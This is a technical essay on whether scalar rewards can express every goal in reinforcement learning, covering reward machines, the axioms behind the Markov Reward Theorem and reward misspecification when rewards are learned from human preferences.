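The last policy is the best overall, even if we allow randomisation. A machine that rewards Bob for taking the opposite makes it the only optimal policy, so the remark is correct for the optimum.

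No reward machine can reproduce Alice's ranking of Bob's policies. Suppose Bob always takes 1 after receiving 0, and takes 1 with probability y after receiving 1. Alice's score is 1 − 1.5y + y², which is 0.5 at both y = ½ and y = 1, but about 0.44 at y = ¾. Under any reward machine, however many states it has, Bob's value changes linearly with y. If y = ½ and y = 1 tie, then every other value of y ties with them, including y = 0, the best policy, which Alice scores at 1.

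Alice can find the optimum without working out the best behaviour herself if she can guess its mean, c. The variance is the smallest possible value of E[(G − c)²] over all choices of c, where G is the total. For a fixed c, the expression

G − 4(G − c)²

is an ordinary utility of the total, and a machine can handle it. In this example, c = 1 gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 the utilities −4, 1 and −2, so Bob aims for a total of exactly 1. In general, if c is the mean of an optimal policy, every policy that maximises this utility is also optimal under Alice's original score. She usually won't know c in advance, but she can try several values and keep the policy with the best score. The search over c then does something that no single reward can.

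### Abilities

Whether a robot satisfies an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on the transition function. If two buildings differ only in whether the door locks, a robot that goes in and stays produces the same run in both, so a reward machine gives it the same reward, as a Markov reward does.

A longer history helps only if it includes a test of the door. If the robot goes in and comes out again, the run shows that the door opens from the inside. But to find out, the robot has to risk getting trapped, which is what Alice wanted to avoid. Records from earlier runs could also contain evidence about the door, but then the reward would depend on more than the current run.

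Alice could define a "no way back" event, and a one-state machine that penalises it would be enough. But the labelling function would need a map, a sensor or a learned estimate to determine whether the door locks. Remembering what Bob has done therefore makes little difference to this task, because the missing information is about what he could do next.

### Tasks, causes and remedies

The table sorts the failures by cause. "Optimum only" means a suitable machine can make the right policy optimal but cannot reproduce the full ranking.

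| Task | Cause of failure | Discounted reward machine | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, laps, coffee delivery | Reward depends on a few facts about the past | Works | A small reward machine |
| Matching an unlimited count, retracing an unlimited path | Required memory has no limit | Works up to a chosen limit | Counters, a stack or a better sensor |
| Cautious utility of the return | Value of a reward depends on the total so far | Exact for a fixed number of steps, otherwise approximate | Store the running total |
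| Sum of objectives with different discount factors | Relative weights keep changing | Approximate | Store the current weights |
| Highest probability of reaching a goal, infinitely many visits | Late steps barely affect the return | Fails when the transition probabilities are unknown | Limit-average reward machine, for the optimum |
| Max-min, probability thresholds, constraints | Score is not an average over runs | Fails in general | Keep the objectives separate and adjust their weights during learning |
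| Mean minus a variance penalty | Score depends on the square of the mean | Optimum only, if it stores the total | Search over target means |
| Penalty for randomness | A run does not show the action probabilities | Fails | Regularised objective |
| Strict priorities | No single number ranks all the policies | Works for any finite set of policies | Ordered list of objectives |
| Keeping the ability to return | Depends on what the environment makes possible | Fails across unknown environments | Sensor or learned estimate of the ability |
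| List that separates policies with identical behaviour | The difference never appears in a run | Fails | Describe the behaviour instead of listing policies |

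## What the results imply for the reward hypothesis

Sutton's hypothesis covers all goals and purposes, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. Max-min, strict priorities and the XOR task all look like such goals. But the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as a goal, what the reward may depend on, or how to add up rewards over time, so a defender can often answer a counterexample by choosing a different interpretation.

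Bowling and colleagues define each phrase of the reward hypothesis precisely and prove which goals satisfy it under those definitions. A December 2026 revision links to a formalisation in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### Goals as preferences over histories

On this account, a goal is a preference over outcomes, and an outcome is a finite history of observations and actions. Because outcomes are partly random, Alice compares probability distributions over histories. For example, she might prefer certain coffee at step 3 to a 50% chance of coffee at step 2 and a 50% chance of none.

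These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines which distributions Bob can bring about. So they already can't express the instruction that Bob should always be able to return to the start, because whether he can depends on the environment as well as on his history.

The next premise connects preferences over histories to preferences over policies. Let Dₙ(π) be the distribution over histories that policy π produces in its first n steps. Alice weakly prefers π₁ to π₂ (likes π₁ at least as much) if, from some step N onwards, she weakly prefers Dₙ(π₁) to Dₙ(π₂). She can therefore prefer a policy that does worse at first.

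Some pairs of policies still cannot be ranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, then −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, while another always earns 0. The first policy's total is 1 after every odd step and −1 after every even step, so if Alice cares about the total, she never settles on either policy.

### What "cumulative sum" means

Bowling and colleagues let the discount depend on the transition, following a proposal by Martha White. After n transitions t₁, …, tₙ, the value of a policy is

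Vₙ = E[r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …]

where each γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If three transitions pay 2, 3 and 5, and the first two have discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 2 + 2.7 + 2.25 = 6.95. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because nothing afterwards counts.

With a discount of 1, rewards are simply added up, which helps with some goals that depend on an infinite run. If Bob receives 1 for each visit to room A, the total from a run with infinitely many visits eventually exceeds the total from any run with finitely many. But when chance is involved, a route with frequent visits and a small risk of getting trapped can earn more than one that guarantees infinitely many visits, as with average reward.

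In the last premise, Bowling and colleagues take "well thought of" to mean that some r and γ rank all policies exactly as Alice does, so making the right policy optimal is not enough.

### Completeness and transitivity

The theorem assumes five axioms. Four are from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the first of these, completeness, requires that for any two distributions, Alice either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

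In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some values may have no common measure. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in length or mass. Happiness and justice may also lack a common measure, as may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The economist Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who holds the preferences.

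Indifference between two options satisfies the completeness axiom, but Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from being unable to compare them. If Alice is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, she must prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk, so if she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

A designer can work around this by leaving some pairs of policies uncompared. In the tasks that Abel and colleagues study, the reward only has to respect the comparisons that Alice, the designer, makes. But the reward still ranks the remaining pairs, and Bob, the learning agent, acts on that ranking. If Alice has no exchange rate between justice and mercy, her reward function will still set one.

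Transitivity requires that if Alice prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Reasonable-looking rules can violate it. For example, if an autonomous taxi has to balance speed, safety and energy use, Alice's preferences can be intransitive when she prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
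| Energy use | C | A | B |

She then prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward can reproduce this cycle, but the cycle also leaves her without a best route, so she needs a different rule rather than another way of stating the objective.

Psychologists have also found many situations in which people's choices violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that the goals people express are distinct from the behaviour that emerges as they pursue them. This answer is weaker when Alice's choices are the only evidence of her goal.

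### Independence

Suppose Alice prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. The first gives her an apple on heads and the second gives her a banana. Both give her chocolate on tails. Independence requires her to prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.

Constraints on expected values violate this axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob chooses left or right twice, which gives four possible histories.

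| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Alice wants to maximize the expected main reward while keeping the expected constrained reward at or above 0. She prefers an even chance of RL or RR, which just meets the constraint, to LL, which violates it. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each option with RR half the time. Both options then meet the constraint, and Alice prefers the one with LL because its expected main reward is ½ rather than ¼. Her preference reverses even though the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

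Constraints violate independence, but one could conclude that independence is too strict. Bowling and colleagues reply that constraints also violate a weaker principle they call sequential consistency, which requires that the best way to continue from a history not depend on histories that could have happened but didn't.

In Szepesvári's left-right example, Bob is allowed to move right from the left state some of the time, because his possible good luck elsewhere offsets the constraint violation. If he reapplies the constraint once he is in the left state, he is not allowed to move at all.

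This argument is good when Bob acts once. It is weaker if Alice runs a fleet of taxis and a regulator limits the average accident rate, because the alternatives actually happen to other taxis. She could treat the whole fleet's history as the outcome, but then she would no longer be stating a separate goal for each taxi.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan add that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cite the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. In its usual form, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first two options produces the second pair, so switching preferences violates independence.

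This objection applies only to some kinds of risk aversion. Someone who maximises the expected square root of their winnings is risk-averse but still satisfies independence. A penalty on variance violates independence, because in the earlier example an even mixture of two equally good policies scored lower than either. Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble with that example to the fifth axiom, but this explains only why the best policy needs memory, not why the ranking still can't be expressed.

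A narrower version of the independence axiom can allow a bonus for acting randomly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to randomness from the environment. Alice can then value a coin toss by Bob differently from the average of its two outcomes, which the unrestricted axiom forbids.

### Continuity

If Alice prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

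Let A be a taxi ride that arrives on time, B one that arrives late, and C a fatal crash. Suppose Alice is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability one in a billion and A otherwise. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, then C must be worth about minus one billion. Continuity guarantees that C has some finite value.

The objection is that Alice may refuse any such exchange. If she gives safety strict priority, she considers every gamble with a chance of a crash worse than arriving late, so no crash probability makes her indifferent between the two. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities that are ordered lists of numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues extended his result to sequences of decisions.

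A defender of continuity can reply that almost everyone who travels by taxi accepts a small risk for convenience. This makes continuity plausible for most everyday goals, but it doesn't show that a strict priority is incoherent.

Bowling and colleagues use their four histories to argue that constraints also violate continuity. Their example uses RR as the unacceptable option, but RR meets the constraint. The argument works if LL is used instead. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and B an even chance of LR or RR. Both meet the constraint, and A has the higher main reward. Any gamble between A and LL violates the constraint unless LL has probability 0, so no such gamble is exactly as good as B.

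### The fifth axiom and the theorem

If Alice's preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks all distributions as she does. A Markov reward needs more structure, because the axioms allow a history's utility to be unrelated to that of slightly shorter or longer histories.

Write t·A for a transition t followed by whatever A describes. The axiom of temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every transition t and all distributions A and B, Alice is indifferent between two gambles:

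- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So a first step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. Suppose a good day is worth 10, a bad day is worth 0, and Bob may have to wait ten minutes beforehand. If the wait has a discount of 0.9, putting it before both days shrinks the difference between them from 10 to 9. If the discount is 1 and Bob is equally likely to have either day, Alice doesn't mind whether the wait comes before the good day or the bad one.

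The Markov Reward Theorem states that Alice's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r, a discount function γ and a utility function u such that the expected value of u ranks distributions as she does, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every transition t and history h. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the discounted sum of rewards. The discount function is the one in the axiom, and the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

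The main step of the proof sets B to the empty history, whose utility is 0, so the equation above becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t) u(A). Defining r(t) as u(t), the utility of the transition alone, then gives the recursion. The fifth axiom therefore nearly restates the recursion in terms of preferences, and the interesting question is whether Alice's goals satisfy it.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding r and γ. Alice gives break-even probabilities, which the algorithm uses to compute the utility of each transition and of the same transition twice in a row. If one coffee is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, then r = 1 and γ = 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. With 25 observations and four actions, there are 100 transitions and about 200 histories to compare, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ deterministic policies on a grid of that size. But the algorithm assumes, without testing, that Alice's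 preferences satisfy the axioms. The formula for γ also divides zero by zero when a transition is worth 0, so she would have to compare some other continuation.

People's attitudes to time can violate the axiom. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, then change their mind on day 100 and take the $100 at once. Under the recursion, waiting 100 days multiplies the difference between the two options by a non-negative number, so it can't reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues cite this as an inconsistency in human preferences.

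A more serious objection is that the past often matters for good reasons. For example, arriving at the office is worth more to Alice if Bob has already fetched the coffee. The reply is to include that fact in the observations, so that the reward can depend on it.

### Where XOR and the unreached state fail

In the XOR task, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in s₀ and s₁. Let A be taking a₂ in s₁, and B be taking a₁ there. If Bob first takes a₁ in s₀, Alice wants A to follow, so

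γ(a₁ in s₀) × [u(A) − u(B)] > 0

If he first takes a₂ in s₀, she wants B to follow, so

γ(a₂ in s₀) × [u(A) − u(B)] < 0

Since discounts can't be negative, the first line requires u(A) to be greater than u(B), and the second requires the opposite. The task therefore violates the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss only the case where Bob begins with a₁, but both first actions are needed for a contradiction, because any utility that ranks A above B is compatible with that case alone.

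Alice's preference for π₂₁ over π₂₂ in the environment where Bob never reaches s₁ fails before the axioms apply. The two policies produce the same distribution over histories after any number of steps. Alice must be indifferent between a distribution and itself, so under the premise that connects histories to policies, she must also be indifferent between the policies. Her preference therefore isn't a goal in the sense of the theorem.

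### Earlier steps towards the theorem

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rational preferences lead to a fixed discount. He used preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and assumed that these preferences don't depend on earlier history. Besides the classical axioms, he required indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour, agreement between plans made before and after an action, and a condition that makes the distant future matter less and less.

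From these he derived a recursion like the one above, in which both the reward and the discount depend on the state and action. He illustrated the need for a variable discount with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the low, middle or high path is worth 100, 0 or 50 respectively, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up.

Suppose jumping from the middle to the low path at once is worth 80, and walking one step first is worth 70. With a fixed discount γ, the reward for a step on the middle path must then be 70 − 80γ. Suppose also that going straight down from the high path is worth 70, and walking one step first is worth 60. The reward for a step on the high path must then be 60 − 70γ. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are −2 and −3, so staying on the middle path forever is worth −20 and staying on the high path forever is worth −30. This order is wrong, and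 no other fixed discount corrects it, because staying on the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more.

Giving each path its own discount solves the problem. A step on the middle path can give a reward of 0 with a discount of 0.875, and a step on the high path can give a reward of 25 with a discount of 0.5. Staying is then worth 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path, as intended, and the values for jumping are also correct.

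Pitis also proved that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the optimal policy its correct value. But that reward can rank worse policies incorrectly, which matters if Bob never finds the optimal one.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from lotteries over finite trajectories instead, and adds only one axiom, memorylessness, to the classical four. Memorylessness requires that Alice's preference between two futures from a state not depend on how she reached that state. Together, the five axioms imply that a trajectory's utility is the reward for its first step plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest.

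A plain sum, without a multiplier, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Alice can then replace the opening of a trajectory in one part of a gamble without changing her preference, even if the other parts of the two gambles differ. Under an even stronger axiom, she cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends. That fits chess or freestyle swimming, but not figure skating, where the whole performance counts.

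Bowling and colleagues state that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if discounts may be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof requires the discount to be strictly positive. A discount of 0 makes all futures after the transition equally good, which memorylessness forbids if Alice had a preference between them. Bowling and colleagues limit discounts to at most 1 in their theorem, while Pitis allows larger ones as long as they still discount in the long run.

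The two groups draw different conclusions from similar mathematics. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that a summed reward may not be enough to express Markov preferences, because some of these preferences also need a multiplier. Bowling and colleagues include the multiplier in their definition of "cumulative sum", so under their definition the same preferences satisfy the hypothesis.

That choice matters more when Alice sends Bob the rewards, because Bowling and colleagues have her multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it. With a constant discount of 0.9, a coffee that gives a reward of 1 at the first step gives 0.35 ten steps later. The function r is still Markov, but the number Bob receives for the same transition changes over time.

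### Three readings of the hypothesis

Whether XOR refutes the hypothesis depends on what the reward may use as its input.

On the strictest reading of the hypothesis, the reward depends only on the latest transition in Bob's own observations. The fifth axiom must then hold for those transitions. The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about all goals, because delivering coffee in the three-cell corridor is a counterexample.

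An intermediate reading of the hypothesis takes the reward to be Markov in a richer state. Bowling and colleagues allow for this with objective goals, where Alice's preferences concern a stream of observations that she sees but Bob may not. Her observations can include the state of a finite machine. They say this should permit a weaker version of the fifth axiom, which they only sketch.

The recursion shows what changes. Call the machine state q, and give each machine state its own utility function for what happens from then on:

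u_q(t·h) = r_q(t) + γ_q(t) u_q′(h)

Here q′ is the machine state after t. In the original recursion, the same function u appears on both sides, so every past leads to the same ranking of futures. With a reward machine, different pasts can lead to different machine states, whose utility functions may rank A and B in opposite ways. In the XOR task, one machine state's utility function ranks a₂ first in s₁, and the other's ranks a₁ first. The other four axioms still apply in full, because Alice still ranks policies by the expected utility of a complete history.

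Pitis shows how much memory a goal needs by grouping histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. The smallest reward machine similarly groups histories that lead to the same later rewards. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a related idea, in which preferences apply to a plan paired with a summary of the past, which a function updates after each step.

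On the most permissive reading, the reward may depend on the entire history. The four classical axioms are then sufficient. Alice pays Bob the change in utility after each transition:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

For two-step XOR runs, let u be 1 if Bob has switched actions and 0 otherwise. Taking a₂ on the second step then gives u = 1 if his first action was a₁ and u = 0 if it was a₂.

| The reward depends on | Axioms required | Coffee in the corridor | Unlimited parcel count | Max-min of expected values |
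|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest transition in Bob's observations | All five | No | No | No |
| Latest transition and a finite machine state | The classical four, and the fifth for product states | Yes | No | No |
| Entire history | The classical four | Yes | Yes | No |

### Is the permissive reading still informative?

The permissive reading of the reward hypothesis still has content, because it excludes max-min objectives, constraints on expected values, variance penalties and strict priorities. These goals violate the independence or continuity axiom even when rewards can depend on memory.

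It also excludes the ranking that puts "never leave" first and all policies that eventually leave tied below it. The earlier proof of this relied on discounting, but the result holds without it. Suppose Bob leaves a room for good with probability α at each step. For any fixed number of steps n, his expected utility is a polynomial in α, whatever utilities Alice gives to the histories. Under this ranking, every α above 0 must tie with α = 1 from some step onwards. There are uncountably many such values and only countably many steps, so infinitely many of them must tie from the same step onwards. From that step on, each polynomial takes the same value at infinitely many points, so it must be constant, and α = 0, which means never leaving, ties as well.

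A limit-average reward of 1 for each step in the room does give this ranking. Bowling and colleagues say their account covers average reward, and prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total. But policies with the same average can have different totals, so their account breaks ties that an average-reward objective would keep.

The permissive reading, though, is little help to a designer. It takes a utility u for every possible history and rewrites the same information as a sequence of rewards. The designer still faces all the difficulty of deciding how the past should count when defining u.

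The intermediate reading is more useful because it adds the testable requirement that a finite summary of the past be enough. That requirement is trivially met if runs have a maximum length, and the useful question is then how many machine states the goal needs. The axioms don't determine that number, because they only distinguish goals that need memory from goals that don't.

### Is reward enough for intelligence?

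*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning, can arise because they help an agent maximise reward. A squirrel that maximises its food supply, for instance, would need to see, remember and plan.

The results on expressivity don't refute this proposal. Bob could develop memory and planning by pursuing a simple Markov reward, even if no such reward expresses the XOR task. Abel and colleagues note that one would have to ask whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour. A proof that reward can express every goal wouldn't establish the proposal either, since a reward may express a goal perfectly and still be useless for learning.

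TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that it offers no specific evidence. The criticism has some force, because if we can always describe successful behaviour afterwards as reward maximisation, observing success doesn't test the hypothesis. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which would leave open how to state the goals.

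In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward matters but not that it should be a single number. They agree that a single number may suffice for abilities such as knowledge and imitation, but argue that social intelligence and the more sophisticated uses of language require an agent to balance several objectives. For example, someone who wants to persuade a colleague may also want to keep that colleague's trust.

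Part of their argument is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies have the values (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4 and one of the extreme policies scores at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise. But if Bob can choose between the extreme policies by tossing a coin, his expected values are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. The argument therefore works only if Bob cannot randomise or Alice cares about the balance within each run.

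As with max-min, a single history-dependent reward can express a balance within each run but not a balance of expected values. The case for several rewards is therefore much stronger for goals about expected values. The dispute is partly about which kind of goal an intelligent agent has.

Silver and colleagues write that one reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. This is correct for weighted objectives when they share a discount factor. Trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk can require the reward to depend on the past, as in the examples of procrastination and of the gamble with 0 or 20 already in hand.

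Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for things such as food, water and social contact. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days, so they conclude that a single signal could not combine the two. These examples show that animals have several signals, but they don't rule out a single number producing the same choices, because a reward could depend on a state that includes the animal's current levels of pain and hunger.

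The argument from flexibility is more convincing. If Bob receives separate rewards for speed and safety, he can learn about both and adapt quickly when Alice changes their relative importance. He can't tell from a single combined number how much came from each. This is a good reason to give an agent several rewards even if one could express its current goal.

### Preferences as one language among others

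Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis one of three dogmas of reinforcement learning, though they add that it hardly deserves the name. Sutton offered it as a way to organise thinking about goals, and it has guided much of the field's successful work. They want researchers to abandon the other two dogmas, the focus on environments instead of agents and the idea that learning ends when an agent finds a solution. For the reward hypothesis, they recommend only that designers know which axioms they accept when they write down a reward and consider other ways of stating goals.

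The theorem's first premise is also open to question. A preference relation is only one way to describe goals, and there are probably others. If some purposes don't take the form of comparisons between outcomes, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Abel and Ho, two of the same authors, later lean toward the opposite view. They speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can ultimately be expressed as some kind of preference relation. They treat reward as syntax and preference as meaning, so further rules have to connect the two. One rule specifies how rewards add up to a value, and another specifies how values relate to Alice's ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues chose one set of rules, and other choices would give different theorems.

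Different reward functions can rank policies in the same way. Suppose Alice picks a bounded function φ of the state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Over an endless run, the discounted added terms cancel except for −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by this same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but Bob may learn faster because he gets feedback earlier.

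Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what they can express and how easily an agent can compute with them. They group reward machines with temporal logic, which they describe as more expressive than Markov reward and still compatible with standard planning methods. They also list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, although each can express some rankings the other cannot.

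## When the formalism itself causes misspecification

When an agent trained with rewards does something its designer didn't want, the usual advice is to choose the reward more carefully or collect more data about what people prefer. This helps only if some reward of the kind the designer is using can express the task. Otherwise, no choice of reward values will work. Skalse and Abate draw this conclusion from their theorems, and add that most algorithms that learn a reward from people's judgements try to fit a single Markov reward.

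A designer can misspecify a reward by choosing the wrong one from a class that contains a suitable reward, or by using a class that has none.

### A wrong choice

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a three-state example in which Bob should maximise his average reward per step. He spends most of his time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes him to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. He can stay there, or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state.

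Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Suppose Alice instead thinks of the intermediate state as progress and gives it a reward of 5. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105/102 ≈ 1.03 per step, so Bob stays there and never reaches the goal. Any reward above 0.99 for that state has the same effect.

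A learning algorithm can make this mistake too. The standard method shows people pairs of short clips and assumes they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people may also look at where each clip ends, and prefer the one that leaves Bob closer to the goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose this way, and consider pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state. If the comparisons link all the states, with unlimited data the learned reward of each state is its long-run value plus a constant. In the example, the learned rewards are 0 for the common state, 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal, plus this constant. With these rewards, Bob again stays in the intermediate state.

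More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the assumption about how people choose. A better model of people's choices could lead Alice to the right reward (0, −1 and 100). That reward is Markov, so she doesn't need a richer class of rewards.

Better feedback can also help people tune rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, to match an expert's preferences between 15 pairs of video clips. All 11 saw the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw a score from −1 to 1 that measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with the expert's. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit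 is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The study also assumed that the eight features were enough to express what the expert wanted.

### Fitting a reward to XOR preferences

In the XOR task, the equivalent assumption is false. Alice prefers each of the acceptable policies, π₁₂ and π₂₁, to each of the rejected ones, π₁₁ and π₂₂, which gives four comparisons. Under every Markov reward, V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, and rearranging this gives

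V₁₂ − V₁₁ = −(V₂₁ − V₂₂)

V₁₂ − V₂₂ = −(V₂₁ − V₁₁)

If a reward correctly ranks π₁₂ above π₁₁, it must wrongly rank π₂₁ below π₂₂ by the same margin. The other two comparisons conflict in the same way, so a Markov reward can satisfy at most two of the four strict comparisons.

Most methods for learning rewards from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that Alice prefers x to y is σ(Vₓ − Vᵧ), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). They choose the rewards that make her answers most likely. If d is V₁₂ − V₁₁, the first pair of conflicting comparisons has probability σ(d) × σ(−d), which is largest at d = 0, where it equals ¼. The same is true of the second pair. The best fit therefore gives all four policies the same value and each of Alice's answers a probability of ½, even though she was certain of every answer.

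The best fit stays the same if Alice answers each question a thousand times, or if she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. It changes if some questions come up more often than others. Suppose Alice compares π₁₂ with the rejected policies three times as often as she compares π₂₁ with them. The best fit then has σ(d) = ¾, so π₁₂ is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above both rejected policies and π₂₁ is 1.10 below them. The learned reward ranks one of Alice's acceptable policies last only because it came up less often.

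The agreement score from the landing study would not help her either. It depends on the number of correct comparisons minus the number of incorrect ones, and here those numbers are equal for every Markov reward. The score is therefore always 0, or undefined if all the policies tie.

A reward machine whose state records Bob's last action gives the acceptable policies 4.74 and the rejected ones 0. It gets all four comparisons right and assigns each of Alice's answers a probability of σ(4.74), or 99.1%.

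Alice can check for this problem by answering the same questions several times. If a fitted probability of ½ meant that she had no preference, her answers would vary. If her answers are consistent and even the best-fitting reward can't predict them, the class of rewards is probably too narrow.

With a richer class, more data helps again, because the four comparisons don't determine which machine is right. The machine that remembers Bob's first action also gets them all correct, with values of 9 and 4.26. The two machines disagree about a run in which Bob reverses the order of his actions every round. The last-action machine gives this run 4.74, the same as the acceptable policies. The first-action machine gives it 4.52, about half of what the acceptable policies earn. One more comparison, using this run, would settle which machine Alice wants. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State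 Trajectories* describes a related method for learning a machine from behaviour, which requests extensions of particular runs instead of collecting more runs at random.

### Learned reward models with and without memory

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) measured how much worse a learned reward is without memory. In one of their five tasks, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key elsewhere, but the state contains only the agent's position. A program that knew the true reward labelled each run with its total reward. The researchers trained one neural network that predicts each step's reward separately, and three recurrent networks that carry information from step to step.

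On the key task, the mean squared error of the predicted totals was 7.76 for the Markov network and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the recurrent ones, averaged over ten repeats. The researchers also swapped labels between runs to test how labelling mistakes affected the networks. On almost every measure, the best recurrent network did better than the Markov network with perfect labels until at least 30% of the recurrent network's labels were swapped.

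Agents that were trained on the learned rewards and could see the recurrent network's memory performed nearly as well as agents that had both the true reward and the missing information, and in two tasks they did better. Agents that had the true reward but not the missing information performed poorly, so both the reward model and the agent needed the memory.

Early and colleagues designed all five tasks so that the current state would not be enough. They knew that two numbers could hold the necessary memory, and gave the recurrent networks two. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a model does without memory on tasks that need it, but not how often people's judgements depend on memory. Some of the dependence on history may also be bias. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, for instance, and a network with memory could learn this habit along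 with their goals. Alice would have to decide whether Bob should act on it.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) includes the memory from the start. The designer supplies an automaton for the task, and a program uses it to rank pairs of runs, mainly by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order and then by how close it came to the next one. Suppose each completed subgoal adds 100 points and each cell of remaining distance subtracts 1. A run that ends three cells from the office with coffee scores 97, and a run that ends one cell from the coffee machine without coffee scores −1. The learner fits a reward on the combined states of the environment and automaton. It uses only the order of the scores, so the designer need not choose the points precisely.

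Alinejad and colleagues report that their agents often outperformed ones trained with reward machines, and prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy under certain conditions, including that the class of rewards can express the true objective. Muslimani and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in their proof that random errors in the labels do not change the best reward under their learning method. These guarantees address errors in choosing a reward from the class, so they do not apply when the class cannot express the objective. Muslimani and colleagues also note that most methods for learning from preferences still closely follow the standard approach, which adds up a separate reward for each step.

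A more recent experiment isolates the effect of memory. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model to estimate an agent's progress from images shown in random order. They measured how well its estimates matched the true order over 200 successful runs, with 1 being a perfect match.

On the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", the model scored 0.54. It scored 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, so that each image contained the relevant history. It scored 0.99 when a program split each run when the agent reached the triangle and the model judged the two parts separately. Splitting the question made almost no difference on "reach a red object or a triangle", which requires no memory (0.93 and 0.94). Most of the improvement on the first task therefore seems to come from supplying the memory, not from simplifying the questions.

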